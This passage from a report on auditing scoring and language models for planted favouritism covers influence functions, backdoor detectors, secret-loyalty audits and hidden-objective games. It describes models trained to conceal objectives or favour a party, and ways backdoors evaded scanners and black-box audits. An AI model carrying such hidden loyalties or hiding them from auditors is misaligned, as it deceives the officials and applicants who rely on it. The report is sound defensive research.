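The auditor would have to link eight of the twenty to meet the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00001. Seven would just miss it.

Matching by name can miss real connections and create false ones. Khwaja and Mian could not identify firms run by a politician's relatives or close friends, and they may have mistaken some directors for politicians with the same name. They show that such errors make the measured favouritism too small on average. In a search for individual beneficiaries, a wrong match could also add a stranger's successes to an innocent person's record. The Florida prize list had no unique identifiers, and winners' names could appear with or without a middle initial.

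A beneficiary who wins only once leaves no run of successes, so investigators have to look for personal connections instead, as they did in the Hot Lotto case. Grouping decisions by handling official can help when one person sells favours to many strangers. Suppose 100 officials each handle 2,000 applications, and one of them approves 50 weak files that each had a 0.2 chance of approval. That adds 40 to the official's total surprise. With a fairly accurate reference model, totals for honest officials would typically vary by about 14, so 40 would put the official near the top of the list, but it would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 100 officials.

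### Reference models that learn the favouritism

Training the reference model on the programme's own past decisions avoids the expense of regrading thousands of files, but it can hide favouritism. If those decisions include years of approvals for the family, the model may learn that companies at a certain address usually succeed. It might then give each of the twenty a 0.9 chance of approval, for an expected total of 18, and the actual total of twenty would look ordinary.

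Removing names and addresses from the training data helps, though a distinctive combination of sector, size and location can still identify a company. A stronger safeguard is to predict each owner's results with a model trained only on other owners' files, but this also depends on linking companies to their owners correctly. Neither safeguard helps if someone altered the input records, so the model should take figures such as turnover from the tax register.

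Models trained on known corruption have a related weakness. Odilla (2024), in *Unfairness in AI Anti-Corruption Tools*, examined three Brazilian tools, including one that estimates corruption risk among public officials and another that estimates it in public contracts. Interviews with law enforcement officials involved in developing such tools, together with official reports, suggested that the training data came from earlier anti-corruption work. Such data show whom investigators caught, which depends on where they chose to look. A model trained on them may keep directing investigators to the same kinds of people and give a low score to a type of favouritism that nobody has yet investigated.

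### From a flag to an investigation

Odilla warns that flags from these tools can lead to investigations, dismissals and penalties for companies, and that outsiders can't examine the algorithms. The developers had not considered the risk of unfairness when they designed the tools. Even a suspended grant payment during a mistaken inquiry could ruin a small company. Officials under suspicion may find it hard to clear themselves if the only evidence is a score they can't inspect.

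The programme can reduce the harm by treating a flag only as a reason to read files. Investigators can receive the flagged files mixed with ordinary ones, without knowing which are which, so that the flag doesn't influence their reading. If they find the flagged files strong, the reference model was probably wrong and the inquiry can end before anyone outside hears of it. If the files are weak, investigators still have to rule out a published exemption, a shared template or an honest official's mistake before they treat the approvals as favouritism.

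Courts also expect more than improbable numbers. Chassang and Kawai note that suspicious bidding alone is often not grounds for legal action in the United States, and that most usable evidence against cartels comes from members who confess in return for leniency. In the grant programme, the equivalent evidence would be an edited record, an unexplained rule or a person who admits making the change.

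## Inspecting training data and models for planted exceptions

The model's training data or parameters may explain the family's approvals. An auditor with access to both can search them using methods from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models and defences against them. Researchers have tested these methods mainly on image classifiers and language models in which the planted behaviour affects many inputs. An exception that affects only twenty files out of 200,000 is much harder to find.

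### Tracing a decision to training records

If the scoring model approves one of the family's weak applications, the auditor may want to know which training records caused this. The direct method is to retrain the model without each record in turn and see how the score changes. With 200,000 records and one minute per run, that would take about 139 days, and it would be infeasible for a large language model.

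Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), they come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. If the auditor removes training record z, the score s of file x changes by roughly:

change in s ≈ (1/n) × ∇s(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training records, L(z) is the model's error on record z, and ∇ is the gradient, the rate of change with respect to each parameter. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average error curves around the trained parameters. Its inverse converts the gradient of one record's error into a shift in the parameters.

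A model with a single parameter, θ, shows how the formula works. Suppose θ is the approval rate among ten past applications from one industrial estate, and the model gives that score to every new applicant from there. Four of the ten records are labelled "approved", but someone forged three of those labels, so the family's new application scores 0.4. If the error is ½(θ − y)², with y equal to 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, then H and ∇s are both 1, and ∇L for an approved record is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. The formula predicts that removing one approved record will change the score by −0.6/10, or −0.06, while the true change is −0.067.

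The genuine approval has exactly the same influence as the three forged ones. Influence shows which records affected the decision, so someone still has to compare them with the original case files to find out which are false.

The estimate also becomes less accurate as the auditor removes more records. Adding the estimates for the three forged records gives a change of −0.18, but retraining without them would lower the score by 0.26, to one approval in seven. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing several records even in simple models, especially when a model has many parameters relative to its training records. Their corrected version takes little extra computation and detects a type of poisoning that the original would miss.

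For deep models, the standard mathematical fixes that make H usable also change what the formula estimates, as *Under the Influence* explains, so the result may no longer describe the effect of removing a record. *MAGIC* (2025) avoids much of this difficulty by calculating how one specific model would have turned out with different data, instead of an average over many possible training runs. Its predictions match the effects of real removals almost perfectly, including for language models. But the calculation follows the original training run, so the auditor needs the data, code and order in which the model processed the records. A supplier may not have kept all of these, or may refuse to share them.

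Some tools start from a single wrong decision, as the auditor would. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes two. Poison Forensics repeatedly groups training records and discards those that don't explain the decision, while GAS ranks records by a rescaled influence estimate. Both performed worse when the training data were unbalanced, which could be a serious weakness if a few dozen of the family's records are mixed in with hundreds of thousands of others.

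### Checking labels and retraining

An auditor can run a label audit without first finding a suspicious decision. The auditor splits the training data into ten parts, trains a model on nine, predicts the labels in the tenth, and repeats until every record has a prediction. A caseworker then reviews the records whose labels strongly contradict their predictions. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews the use of influence functions for the same purpose.

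If 10% of the labels in 200,000 training records are honest mistakes, a complete list of wrong labels would contain those 20,000 mistakes along with the forged labels. The auditor can narrow the list by grouping the records by owner and by the official who entered each label, as in a search of decision records. The auditor should keep all of one owner's records in the same part of the data, as with a reference model.

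Suppose this search turns up 40 doubtful labels that one official entered. The auditor can test whether they explain the family's approvals by retraining the model without them and rescoring the family's files. Training usually involves some randomness, and removing any 40 approvals may lower scores a little, so the auditor also retrains the model 19 times, each time leaving out 40 other approved records chosen at random. If the family's average score falls furthest when the doubtful labels are missing, the p-value is 1/20, as in an identity-swap test with 19 controls. For a small scoring model, this may take less than an hour.

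### Poisoned records that resemble each other

Two methods from 2018, spectral signatures and activation clustering, look for groups of poisoned records in the training data. Researchers designed them for early backdoors in image classifiers and have since developed stronger methods, so their published results are outdated. The two methods still illustrate a problem that affects many later detectors.

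To compute spectral signatures, the auditor runs every training record labelled "approved" through the model and saves the activations from one of its last layers. The auditor then subtracts their average and finds the direction in which the activations vary most. The auditor treats the records furthest along this direction as suspect, removes them and retrains the model.

This works only if the poisoned records share a feature that strongly affects the model, and if there are enough of them to determine the direction in which activations vary most. If the activations have a variance of 1 in some direction, and the shared feature shifts a fraction ε of the records by Δ standard deviations along it, the variance rises by ε(1 − ε)Δ². When 5% of records move by 10 standard deviations, the variance rises from 1 to 5.75, which is easy to detect. When 20 of 100,000 approved records move just as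 far, it rises to only 1.02. Ordinary variation between large and small companies would easily exceed that.

Activation clustering uses the same activations but divides the records for each label into two groups of similar records. A small, clearly separate group suggests poisoning. With only twenty poisoned records, the split would more likely reflect an ordinary difference, such as that between farms and shops. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) also points out that both methods require the poisoned training set, so an auditor can't use them on a purchased model that came without its data.

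### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, searches for planted triggers using only the model and some ordinary inputs. For a classifier that recognises 40 kinds of road sign, the auditor takes each kind in turn and searches for the smallest change that makes the model classify pictures of all the others as that kind. If 39 kinds need a large change and one needs only a tiny sticker, the sticker is probably close to a planted trigger. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes this as looking for a shortcut in the model's decisions.

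A grant model has only two outcomes, so there are only two trigger sizes to compare, rather than forty. Even a model with no planted exception may switch to approval after a small change, such as a higher turnover figure. The method also relies on one trigger working on many inputs. This is true if the model approves any application with the family's company number, and a search limited to identity fields might then find the number. If the model favours the number only on files that resemble the family's own, the trigger works on very few inputs.

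With a conventional scoring model, the auditor can try every company. A trigger could be almost anything, but *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* notes that the parties someone might plausibly want to favour form a finite list. Suppose the company register has five million entries and the model scores 1,000 files a second. Putting each company's full register entry on ten test files would take about 14 hours. The auditor would then look for companies that score far above comparable ones. Because each entry contains a real combination of name, number and address, the search would also find an exception that depends on several of these together. It would still miss one that depends on something in the family's own accounts.

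### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest organised test of backdoor detectors was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen, some clean and some with hidden triggers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) measures success mainly by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen tampered model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

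| Test round | Best AUC from trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment of texts, March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 |

The perfect score in the last row comes from a round in which every planted trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators ran the four best detectors, all with perfect scores, on models with less reliable triggers, the worst fell to roughly the level of guessing. However, only 12 such models were available, and in an earlier question-answering round most detectors lost less than 0.05. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) also found that detectors with good benchmark results became unreliable when the intensity of the backdoor training changed, although it tested only one model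 and two datasets.

One winning language-model detector, BAIT, looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. It tries each token (a word or part of a word) as the start of a response and checks whether the model continues with unusually predictable text. Across 125 models, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. This is a good way to find a planted slogan, but it would probably not help with a model that answers "approve" or "refuse", because a one-word answer has no continuation to predict and half of all applicants legitimately receive it.

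TrojAI teams also trained detectors to recognise statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. This approach was fast and worked best on small models with a set of reference models for comparison, but it was much weaker on large ones. A grant programme's scoring model may well be small, but reference models would be harder to get because someone would have to train them for the purpose.

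### Language-model scanners in 2026

Language models memorise some of their training data, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that backdoored models repeat their poisoned examples especially readily. The paper's scanner prompts a model with the special markers that normally open a conversation and picks out suspicious phrases from the output. It then checks whether each phrase affects the model as a trigger typically would, by making it concentrate on the phrase almost regardless of the rest of the prompt and making its response much more predictable. A fragment of the trigger is often enough, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact wording.

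*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it needs access to the model's parameters. Its reliance on memorisation may be a weakness, since Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorised examples in a backdoored model they had trained. If someone had trained the grant programme's model on forged assessments, the scanner might reveal the family's names, but the names alone would prove little because the honest training files also contain thousands of names.

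Haselhorst and colleagues build a comparison model by training a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on 518 groups of test prompts and rank the groups by how much the two models' activations differ.

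One of the suspect models inserted a particular quotation when a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. Prompts containing the trigger differed from ordinary prompts by about 204 standard deviations, and near misses differed by about 4. Another backdoor required both a claim to work for the federal government and a question about policy. For that backdoor, prompts with the trigger differed by 7 standard deviations and near misses by 4. The method scored 0.74 for the Harry Potter backdoor and 0.32 for the one with two conditions, on a scale where a perfect ranking of the top ten groups scores 1 and random order scores about 0.02. An exception for one family may also depend on several details together, so 0.32 is probably the better guide to how well the method would detect it.

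The grant programme has an advantage because its archive contains the family's real applications. If those files activate the exception, they should show a large difference between the two models. But about 5% of the training examples in these experiments contained the trigger, roughly 500 times the family's share of applications. A much rarer exception may not leave as clear a trace.

### Comparing versions before and after an update

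Someone may add an exception during a routine update. If the programme has kept the previous version, the auditor can run the old and new versions on last year's 200,000 files, with the threshold and surrounding rules unchanged, and list every decision that differs.

A cluster of changed decisions stands out because an update should leave most decisions the same. Suppose a legitimate update turns 2% of refusals into approvals. The chance that three particular companies all benefit is 0.02³, or 0.000008. Among 5,000 groups of three, the auditor would expect about 0.04 to benefit by chance, compared with about 40 in the search of decision records. Comparing decisions before and after the update can therefore identify a small favoured group that the records would not, provided that the changes are independent. They may not be independent if, for example, the update gives more credit for seasonal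 staff. Three related farms may then all gain for the same legitimate reason, but unrelated farms with similar files should gain too.

For a language model, the auditor also has to allow for each version's noise floor. If the exception was already in the older version, comparing the two versions' decisions won't reveal it.

The auditor can also compare a model's parameters before and after an update. In a simple scoring model, this may mean reading a list of fifty weights and finding that the weight for one postcode has jumped. A language model has far too many parameters for that, so Khilar's method subtracts the original model's parameters from the updated model's and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then repeats the calculation for about five clean updates of the same model and looks for a token that stands out only in the suspect update.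 The comparison with clean updates is essential because even two unrelated clean updates produced similar token rankings, with a correlation of 0.78.

In one example, the planted trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model. It ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. Khilar then built models to evade the method, and two approaches defeated it completely, one of them without weakening the backdoor. The models were also small, with at most about a billion parameters. The method is weakest on common words, so it might find an unusual surname but miss a company called Green Valley Farms.

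### Planted exceptions and memorised cases

A model can single out one applicant without anyone intending it. Suppose the programme once approved a heavily indebted hospital because a ministry had guaranteed its loans. If the training record leaves out the guarantee, the model may memorise that this hospital gets approved despite its debts. A scanner or an identity-swap test could then flag the hospital as a beneficiary.

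TrojAI researchers found a similar problem in clean models. Some had learned shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and detectors wrongly flagged these shortcuts as planted triggers. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans and list them among the main causes of false alarms.

The training records are usually the best way to tell the difference. Data attribution should trace the hospital's high score to a record that the case file explains, but it may trace the family's scores to labels that the case files contradict. If it finds no relevant records, the auditor can retrain the model several times from the stored data with the original code. An exception that returns every time comes from the data or the code, while one that never returns suggests that someone changed the parameters after training.

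The breadth of the exception also helps distinguish a memorised case from a planted trigger. A memorised case tends to affect only files that closely resemble it, so adding the hospital's name to a bakery's hopeless application should make little difference. If someone planted a trigger to work on any file, the name would get the bakery approved. A narrow exception may still have been planted, because a few forged records can produce one.

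### Removing an exception without finding it

Theory shows that testing cannot find some planted behaviour, even with full access to the model, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). In their main example, which is similar to the grant programme, a tax authority buys a model that screens returns for fraud with 90% accuracy, unaware that the supplier has built in a secret whitelist of favoured people. Goldwasser and colleagues propose removing such behaviour without first detecting it.

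The simplest defence of this kind is to mask identities before scoring new applications, as an auditor does when rescoring old ones. Masking prevents any exception that depends on the hidden fields from taking effect, but the programme would have to apply any published exemptions separately.

Another defence limits how much each forged training record can affect a decision. *UTrace* (2024) notes that most defences with a mathematical guarantee train a large ensemble of models. In a simple version, the programme splits its training data into 101 parts, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote. Three forged records can change at most three votes, so a refusal by 60 votes to 41 would still stand by at least 57 to 44. Ten forged records in ten different parts could reverse it. Each model also learns from only about 2,000 of the 200,000 records, which may make them less accurate.

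Goldwasser and colleagues don't need the training data. One of their methods applies when the correct score is close to a linear function of the values in the file, as in a points system. To score the family's application, the programme picks two random, ordinary sets of values that lie on a straight line with the family's file, uses the model to score those, and extends the line to the family's file. If the model gives 40 points two steps away and 45 points one step away, the family's file should get 50, even if the model gives it 90 when it scores the file directly. The programme repeats this with other random pairs and takes the median result, in case the exception also affects some of the sets it picks.

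This guarantee depends on assumptions about the correct scores and the range of possible files, and requires the model to be accurate only on most files. But extending the line magnifies small errors. For a file with 50 values, the basic version guarantees a result within 10 points only if the model is within 0.01 points on nearly all files. An improved version magnifies errors less, but under stricter assumptions. If grant scores are close to linear, the programme could also train its own simple model on a few thousand regraded files, which would probably be easier to defend in court.

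Other methods try to clean the model. In one TrojAI image test, a method that corrects a model's activations reduced the triggers' success rate to 7% and kept accuracy on normal images at 96%. Deleting suspicious parameters left the triggers' success rate at 24% and accuracy at 71%. The evaluators could measure this because they knew the triggers, whereas the grant programme would not know whether cleaning had removed an exception it had never found. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as unsolved. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) suggests testing whether adding ten known triggers to a model and then training them out also removes an unknown one.

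Cleaning a model can also destroy evidence of tampering, so the programme should first store an untouched copy. That copy could help investigators, as Wisconsin's old lottery machines did.

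## Auditing language models for loyalty to one party

Backdoor scanners and data checks mostly look for a fixed output, such as an approval. But a language model that reads bids, CVs or case files also writes text that officials rely on, and it can favour an applicant in that text without changing any score.

Suppose two companies apply for a grant, and each finished four of its last five projects on time. The model's summary of one application says that the company has a record of timely delivery, while its summary of the other says that the company recently delivered a project late. Both statements are defensible, but an official who reads only the summaries may well approve one company and refuse the other. An assistant that answers applicants' questions might also favour one company by telling it exactly which certificate is missing from its file, while sending everyone else a link to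 the guidance.

An identity-swap test can detect favouritism in a model's summaries if the auditor turns the text into numbers. Caseworkers first list the important facts in each of 50 files, say four strengths and four weaknesses. The model then summarises every file under the suspected beneficiary's identity and under a set of control identities, and a reader who can't see the names ticks off the facts each summary mentions. Summaries under a typical control name might mention 160 of the 200 weaknesses, while those under the suspected beneficiary's name mention 120. The auditor can then use a permutation test to rank the suspected beneficiary among the controls, as with scores. A checklist misses tone, so the reader should also rate how favourable each summary sounds.

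A model could also help the family by describing competitors' bids more harshly. To detect this, the auditor has to leave a competitor's file unchanged and vary whether the family is bidding against that company. Putting the family's name on other companies' files won't reveal the harsher treatment.

### How broad a loyalty can be

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. It calls that actor the principal, which in the grant programme would be the beneficiary. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises the paper, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally. Grok 4's 2025 searches for Elon Musk's posts would not meet that condition if xAI's explanation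 is right.

Much of this research concerns far higher stakes than grants. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that AI systems could pass secret loyalties on to later generations of AI until loyal systems are working in institutions such as the military.

Kwon and colleagues describe loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects the output. The narrowest loyalties appear only with a trigger the attacker chose in advance, while with the broadest the model continuously assesses the context for itself. Action breadth is the range of actions the loyalty can produce, from one action fixed in advance to whatever the model selects using its own judgement.

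In the grant programme, a model that approves any file containing one company number has an ordinary backdoor, narrow in both activation and action. A model that is broad in both might soften its summaries of the family's files, find extra faults in a rival's budget and recommend a rule change that benefits the family. Broad activation probably helps an auditor, because more test files will bring out the favour, but detection is harder when the action is broad, because a scanner that searches for one planted response has no single response to find.

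### Four teams and one hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective without knowing in advance what it was. The objective involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher marks if they contain chocolate. They then trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit such errors and hide that it was doing so. Detecting loyalty to a person is a similar problem, because auditors must again trace many scattered oddities to one undisclosed cause.

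Four teams investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to identify more than 90% of the supposed errors and name them as the cause of one odd habit, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself.

| Team | Access | What led to the objective | Hours with someone working | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and training data | Sparse autoencoder | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model and training data | Sparse autoencoder and prefilled answers | 11 | 31 |
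| 3 | Model and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers and keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Did not find it | More than 14 | More than 70 |

A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into a large number of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. The auditor can then look up training texts that activate each feature. Team 1's only researcher entered a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors" and found that it activated a feature for errors in reward models. The training texts that activated this feature described the errors.

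Team 3 prefilled the model's answers by writing the first few words and letting the model continue. One opening imitated private notes about what not to mention. Among hundreds of continuations, the team noticed repeated references to reward models and to an Oxford study. It was about to search the training data for those terms when another search, for a fictional person's name, found one of the invented documents. Marks and colleagues consider the lead from the name an accident of their set-up, but think the planned search would have worked immediately.

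All three successful teams therefore found the answer in the training data. The invented documents made up one in 10,000 of about 4.5 million texts, the same as the family's share of the grant applications. But these documents described the errors in plain words, while forged grant records would probably look like ordinary approvals, with no text explaining whom they were meant to help. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that explicit documents may have made the game unrealistically easy for teams with the data.

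They also found that Team 1 could have replaced its autoencoder with semantic search, a simpler tool that ranks documents by similarity of meaning and found the same documents when given the same sentence. An auditor still needs some idea of what to search for. In a grant programme, the names of suspected beneficiaries would be a natural start.

Team 4, made up of researchers from outside Anthropic, identified fewer than 15% of the model's planted habits. The task was possible in principle with queries alone, since Team 3 had obtained the key terms that way. But Team 4 had no data to rule out rival explanations. The game can't show which technique is fastest, because only four teams took part and they differed in size and experience.

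### Detection with and without the beneficiary's name

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) audited models loyal to a particular politician. The models behaved normally in most conversations, but encouraged users with extreme views to take harmful action that would benefit him. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations designed to bring it out, in each of the three main models (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters).

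The researchers applied five fixed black-box techniques, including direct questions and prefilled answers, and varied what the auditor knew. The auditor detected nothing when it knew only that the model might have a hidden objective, when it knew that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when it also knew which conditions activated that loyalty. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the detection rate rose, but to no more than 17% for any technique on any of the main models. The best result, five detections in 30 attempts, came from directly questioning the 7-billion-parameter model.

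Each figure comes from 30 attempts, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%, and the 17% result is compatible with one from 7% to 34%. Low detection rates can still be useful if the auditor can easily repeat the test. At a rate of 5%, close to the average across techniques when the auditor knew the name, 60 independent attempts would give about a 95% chance of at least one detection.

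It is hard to tell when a detection is real, because models under this kind of questioning often invent hidden loyalties that fit the question. In these audits, a language model first judged the answers. People then checked its 106 positive findings against the known description of the loyalty and confirmed only 71. A real auditor doesn't have that description, so they should treat an answer that names the family as beneficiary only as a reason to investigate.

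An auditor can check a suspicion better by repeating the test with other names in the beneficiary's place. When the auditor also knew the activation conditions, the fixed techniques detected loyalty to the real beneficiary of the 7-billion-parameter model in nine of 50 attempts, and to each of four other people in two to four of 50. This supports the suspicion only weakly, because in a permutation test, ranking first among five names can't give a p-value below 0.2.

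Comparison models matter too. Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditing agent that holds conversations with a model. When they gave Petri both the name and the conditions, readers of the transcripts found loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the main models. But they also found loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of conversations with the smallest model before it was given a loyalty.

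In test conversations designed to bring out the loyalty, the loyal behaviour appeared about 70% of the time for the real beneficiary and at most 1% of the time for other politicians. The audits separated the names far less clearly, largely because their questions didn't recreate the situation that brings out the loyalty. A grant auditor can recreate it by rerunning real applications from the archive under other names.

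Lamerton and Roger's results may also not carry over to grants because their models were small, and because encouraging political violence in conversation is very different from giving a bakery five extra points. Extra points would be harder to notice in a single answer but easier to measure across many answers.

### Reading the training data with a language model

A language model can also read the training data and flag suspicious records. Lamerton and Roger randomly chose 100 conversations from each of several training sets and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5.

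| Poisoned share of training set | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

They note that even one flagged sample is enough to start an investigation. But these counts are tiny, and the poisoned share was far higher than the grant programme would probably face. The three samples together should have contained about 22 poisoned conversations, so the monitor gave its top rating to roughly 40% of them and to about 2% of the harmless ones.

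If the programme's 200,000 training records included twenty forged ones in favour of the family, a monitor with those rates would flag eight of them and about 4,000 others. The auditor could then group the flags by owner. If all twenty forged records came from one owner, the eight flags would stand out, because twenty honest records, each with a 2% chance of being flagged, would produce eight or more flags only about three times in a billion.

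That calculation is optimistic, because poisoned conversations about political violence are much easier to recognise than a forged assessment of a bakery. A monitor asked only how concerning a record is would probably miss the forgery. The programme could instead have the monitor compare each assessment with the original case file and list any praise the file doesn't support. Lamerton and Roger also warn that attackers may be able to create training data that such monitors can't recognise, so a clean result is weak evidence that the data are sound.

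### Automated investigators and white-box tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested automated audits on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Three of the behaviours are close to favouritism: subtly preferring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and slanting summaries to promote the model itself. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model and submitted ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

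The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised that to 58%. It used an auxiliary model to write many varied openings of texts, which the suspect model then continued. White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones, and on the models with the strongest training against disclosure they did slightly worse than ordinary conversation. One tool altered activations to make answers more honest, but it often made the model admit to faults it didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

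The favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers shows how a tool can find an unknown beneficiary. Ordinary conversation rarely revealed it, and none of the white-box tools helped. Another tool had the suspect model write the user's messages as well as its own. Many of these imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic, so the auditing agent compared the feedback the model gave to people from different AI companies. The agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

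In the grant programme, an auditor could similarly have the model write hundreds of imaginary applications and count the company names. A name that appears unusually often would be worth testing, though it might only be common in the training files. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into its model with thousands of examples, so a loyalty learned from a few dozen records may not show up in these counts.

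*LoyalLens*, a software tool for white-box audits, tests for loyalty to one named party. It trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell a loyal model from a control model. The two models' training data differ in only about 120 tokens of the answers. The probe separated the models with a perfect AUC of 1.00, even on prompts that didn't mention the party.

This result is of limited use to an auditor because a probe trained on loyalty to one party did not work for another, and an auditor rarely has a control model that lacks only the loyalty. A programme that has kept its training data could build such a model by leaving out doubtful records, but it would first have to find those records. The models were also small, with under two billion parameters. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* found that the AUC of probes for other behaviours fell by 0.08 to 0.38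 once researchers removed text that gave the behaviour away.

*LoyalLens* also includes a test built on choices between two options. It fits the model's preference for the named party with a formula that separates a constant lean towards the party from a lean that grows with what the party has at stake. In the loyal models, the lean was constant. A grant auditor could make the same distinction by submitting matched applications for €10,000 and €1 million under the suspected party's name and under control names. A bonus that grows with the size of the grant would be harder to explain innocently than a fixed one, which might come from a pleasant-sounding name.

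### How models treat their own makers

The company that made a language model is an obvious party for the model to favour. If a government office uses a model to score bids for AI services, the model's maker may be among the bidders.

*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compared how models from several companies treated controversies involving their own makers and controversies involving other companies. It expresses the difference as a partiality score, which is zero if a model treats its maker like any other company. Grok 4.20 scored 0.183 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.133, compared with 0.037 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.031 for GPT-5.5. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.017, which was not clearly different from zero. The comparison does not show that anyone planted the partiality in a model, since it could also come from its training text.

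*Value Leakage* (2026) used an even simpler swap. It asked models for the probability that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035, in a post that tagged the model's maker, another company or nobody. A model that favours its maker gives a higher probability when the post tags that maker, but Gemini gave a lower one. The researchers collected 21,000 answers from each model, so they could measure much smaller shifts than an audit with 30 attempts could.

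A scoring task is closer to what the grant programme does. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), language models graded cybersecurity plans written by ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, first without names and then with each plan under another model's name. The researchers found no clear sign that graders raised the mark when a plan carried their own name. This is good evidence about those models and that task, but a model that grades anonymous plans fairly could still play down a scandal at its maker in a summary. An auditor should test every kind of output that officials rely on.

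### From a few dozen suspects to thousands

Secret loyalties are plausibly easier to find than other hidden flaws in AI models. Kwon and colleagues point out that a loyalty has a specific beneficiary, which gives defenders something to look for. Few people have both the means and the motive to corrupt a leading AI company's model. A list of heads of government and AI executives might contain a few dozen names, and adding every employee with access to the training systems might bring it to one or two thousand. Auditors could test a model for loyalty to each person on the list. Companies also train their models separately, so a person who corrupts one company's model has probably not corrupted its competitors' models, and auditors can compare them.

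Local favouritism weakens the first advantage. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of plausible beneficiary and activation condition, but warn that the amount of testing grows quickly. With 30 beneficiaries, 20 conditions and 20 conversations per combination, the auditor needs 12,000 conversations. If any of 100,000 companies applying to the grant programme could be the beneficiary, the same search needs 40 million.

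The grant auditor's list of suspects is long, but it includes every company that has already gained from the system, because they are all in the archive. A list of world leaders can't be complete in this way. The auditor can also use real applications instead of guessed conditions. Putting each of the 100,000 names on the same ten borderline files would cost $10,000 at one cent per score. Some company will come first by luck, so this search can only produce a shortlist, say the top 100, to test again on new files with more controls.

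The shortlist would catch large advantages but miss small ones. If a file's score has a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, a company with a 10-point advantage would almost certainly be in the top 100. A company with a 2-point advantage would be in the top 100 only about 3% of the time. The search would also miss a loyalty that affects only the family's own files.

### Comparing models from different companies

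To use the second advantage, the auditor runs the archive through a model from another company and lists the applications that the programme's model approved and the other refused. The list will be long, because capable models often disagree for reasons unrelated to favouritism. If it contains 5% of all applications, it will have 10,000 files. The auditor again groups these by owner. The chance that three particular applications are all on the list is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. Among 5,000 groups of three, the auditor would expect about 0.6 to be on the list by chance, compared with 40 in the search of decision records alone. One owner's applications may resemble each other, which makes such coincidences more common.

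The two models also have to be independent. Two recruitment platforms may both run on the same company's model, so comparing the platforms would not test that model. Even models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they may all favour a famous firm. A small family business is unlikely to appear much in that text, so the shared text is a less likely explanation if models favour it.

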